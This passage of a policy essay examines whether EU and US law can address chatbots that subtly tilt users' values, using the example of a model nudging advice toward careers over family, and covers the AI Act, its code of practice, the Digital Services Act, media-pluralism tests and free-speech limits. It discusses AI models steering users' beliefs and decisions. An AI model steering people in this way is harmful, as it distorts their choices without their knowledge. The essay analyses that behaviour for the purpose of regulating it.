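| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably not, if the imbalance came from training text |
| The techniques substantially impair an informed decision, and the person decides differently as a result | Possibly, but one family could hardly prove it |
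| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Doubtful, since the move may turn out well |
| A plausible causal link connects the technique, the decision and the harm | Hard to show without the developer's data |

The ban is broader than this result suggests. It covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a company can break the law without meaning to distort anyone's decisions. The Commission's guidelines apply the rule on subliminal techniques to the formation of values and opinions as well as to decisions. They also take scale and cumulative effects into account when assessing harm.

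But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effect on individuals must still be significant in each case. Suppose a tilt raises the chance that an eldest child moves abroad from 50 to 51 percent. Among a million such families, about 10,000 more children leave, yet no family can show that its child is one of them. A law that applies only when an individual is seriously harmed will not cover this kind of influence, however large its total effect. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out, so a court could take a different view.

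### How the code of practice treats manipulation

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers before anyone proves harm. According to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), Xinhua's report on the Commission's announcement, developers of general-purpose models must publish sufficiently detailed summaries of their training content. These summaries could reveal, for example, that a model learned mostly from English-language websites. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks, including harmful manipulation.

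A voluntary code of practice gives those developers one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

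A signatory to the code has to analyze each risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. In most cases it must also use independent outside evaluators. The code calls for giving evaluators the system prompt and relevant training data where appropriate, and treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. On paper, these requirements are a stronger basis for outside scrutiny than access that a developer grants voluntarily and can withdraw.

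The definition fits a propaganda campaign better than an unintended tendency to favor careers. Google DeepMind (2026) follows the narrower reading in its safety framework, which tracks whether people could misuse a model to change beliefs and behavior in ways that lead to severe harm. The code's signatories are still working out which situations to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they have discussed scenarios involving chatbots and widely distributed AI content.

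Signatories must also look for other risks, such as harm to democratic processes and concentration of power. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model's wide reach strengthens the case for counting a risk but is not enough by itself. Directional bias may fail this test, because researchers have also found it in small and old models, and its danger comes mainly from how many people use the model.

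Some of the politicians who negotiated the AI Act objected to this approach while the code was still a draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) complained that the draft made assessing risks to democracy voluntary. Their examples of such risks included developers whose models "adopt more extreme political positions". They argued that a model's reach could be reason enough to require an assessment. The final code asks signatories to consider democratic processes, but keeps the link to advanced capabilities.

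The public sees less of developers' risk reports than the regulator does. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers publish summaries of these reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details if publishing them would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), adds that the Commission can demand documents and order corrections. Anyone can now file a complaint, and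 people who work with developers can report violations confidentially.

The complaint system gives the public a way to get problems corrected without depending on a developer's goodwill. But users can report only problems they notice and can connect to a rule.

The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters recommended a safety unit of 100 and expected the rules for advanced models to apply to 5 to 15 developers, which would leave about two to seven of the current staff for each. With so few people, the Commission will probably put cyberattacks and dangerous weapons ahead of changes in users' value priorities.

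### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to influence that comes from having many users, because its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, elections and users' well-being.

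The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. But ChatGPT may answer a request for advice without searching the web. They argue that the assessment could still cover the chat function as a "related system". The Commission has not yet decided whether it does.

Access to data may matter more than the risk assessment, which OpenAI carries out itself. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study risks to society. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could help researchers find out whether different groups get different advice. Other researchers can use only publicly accessible data, and most chatbot conversations are private.

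### The pluralism test for media mergers

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, comes closest to addressing the concern that a few AI developers could steer public values. It requires EU countries to have a way of assessing whether a media merger would significantly harm pluralism and editorial independence, separately from its effect on competition. Authorities must consider how the merger would affect the formation of public opinion, including online, as well as safeguards for editors and whether the businesses could survive without the deal. A European board of media regulators can give an opinion, but the national authority makes the decision.

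If OpenAI bought a newspaper publisher, the test could take ChatGPT into account. But the test applies only to mergers, and ChatGPT gained its audience mainly by attracting users itself. No pluralism authority has to approve such growth. Legislators could instead require a review when a developer's share of the public's attention passes a certain level. The review would need data on people's use of the developer's chatbot for personal and political advice, as well as on overall visits.

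### The gap for slow and diffuse influence

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that EU law leaves a "severe accountability gap" for the tilts they found in AI-edited posts. They say it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test for such tilts or prevent them, and they doubt that a tilt would count as a systemic risk. The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence votes, but a button for improving posts isn't intended to do that. Disinformation rules don't help either, because a tilted post can be entirely true.

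They are less certain about the Digital Services Act. Biased editing could harm freedom of expression and civic discourse, but they want more research to establish that it does, and they doubt that judges would accept the bias alone as a systemic risk. Researchers could then be stuck, because they would need a developer's data to prove the harm that would justify regulation. The Act's data rules address this by letting researchers request data to detect a risk as well as to study one already established.

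### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a law requiring developers to balance their models' answers would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court considered a comparable problem in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Texas had barred large social media companies from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that choosing and ordering posts can be expression, and that a state may not interfere with it just to create what the state considers a better balance of views.

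In Moody, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the First Amendment's protection of content moderation extends to chatbots. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI model is still making an expressive choice. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

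If courts follow Moody, they could protect deliberate steering more than accidental steering. A developer that publishes a constitution and trains its model to express those values can argue that the answers reflect its own editorial judgment. That argument would be weaker for a developer that never noticed its model's lean toward careers, so unintended steering could be easier to regulate.

Disclosure rules have a better chance of being upheld. Under Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, governments can require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and isn't too burdensome. The last column of the table below is a judgment about how courts might apply this standard.

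| Required disclosure | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| The user is talking to an AI | Good |
| A company paid for this recommendation | Good |
| The date and a factual description of each major change to the model | Fairly good |
| The full system prompt | Uncertain, since it may contain editorial choices and trade secrets |
| The model's score on a government test of political bias | Doubtful, since people disagree about what counts as bias |

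A 2024 ruling supports the doubt in the last row. A federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court saw this as compelled speech about controversial subjects. A safer rule might require developers to keep old versions of their models and let independent researchers test them, leaving the researchers to interpret the results.

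American legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots and children. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when users could be misled, and to remind minors to take breaks. Two US Senate bills introduced that autumn would go further. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harm from defective AI products. A lawsuit needs an identifiable injury, so the right to sue would be much more useful to a family whose child a chatbot had encouraged to self-harm than to the 10,000 families in the earlier example.

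### Publicly funded models

A government can fund a public model instead of regulating private ones. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The three institutions published the trained model, their methods and the means to reconstruct the training text, so outsiders can look for the source of any bias.

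Apertus's developers estimated that the main training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million. This leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of answering users' questions, which grows with the audience. Even so, a small country can afford to train such a model. Attracting users is harder, because Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models. It could offer an alternative and still have little effect on the public, like a public broadcaster with few viewers.

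The developers of a public model also have to choose its values. For contested subjects, the makers of Apertus wrote a charter based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it in training. People can inspect these choices, but a public institution still made them.

Public bodies can save money by adapting an existing open-weight model. Peter suggests that a government could offer a chatbot with checked voting information, or that a group of doctors could run one on vaccines. Many organizations could do this because newer fine-tuning methods change only a small part of a model. Peter warns that the original training text would still shape the answers, and that serving a large audience takes costly equipment.

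A commercial developer could also let churches, unions or consumer groups write value profiles for its model. An eldest child, for example, might choose a profile that gives more weight to family. But the model can stop following a profile during a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models drifted noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns. Someone would still have to choose the default profile.

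### Keeping the state from steering

A government strong enough to correct a developer's influence on public values can also substitute its own influence. Peter recalls that governments in 16th-century Europe responded to the printing press by licensing printers. In England, this gave a London guild a near-monopoly that lasted almost two centuries. China's rules for chatbots and the US order on "woke AI" show that governments already want to influence the views expressed in models' output.

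Merger law carries the same risk. A pluralism test protects the public only if the government can't exempt its allies from it. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government Hungarian media outlets gave them to a single foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it to be of national strategic importance.

Several designs make this kind of abuse harder.

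| Design | How it limits the government | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with fixed terms and its own budget | Ministers can't easily punish its members for a decision | President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 |
| A supervisory board with few state members | In 2014 Germany's constitutional court capped state-linked members at one-third for the public broadcaster ZDF | Parties can support sympathetic members from outside government |
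| Several publicly funded developers | No single board chooses the values of every public model | Shared training text can give the models the same tilt |
| Rules on process instead of viewpoint | Officials don't decide which answer is right | A developer can disclose a tilt and keep it |

A regulator's independence matters most where it has discretion. The Commission's power to restrict a model's market access could deter a developer from harming users, but any official with such power could also use it to quietly request friendlier answers. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the US Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Pressure applied in private is hard to prove, so a law that gives a regulator power over models should also require the regulator to publish its requests to developers.

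Process rules leave officials with the least control over what models say. A viewpoint rule might order chatbots to give family duty as much weight as career. A process rule would require a developer to let independent researchers measure whether a new version changes users' priorities, and to publish the results before releasing it to everyone. The researchers should choose which priorities to measure, because officials could use that choice to influence the outcome. If the researchers found a shift toward careers, the developer could still release the model, but families could learn about the shift before asking it for advice.
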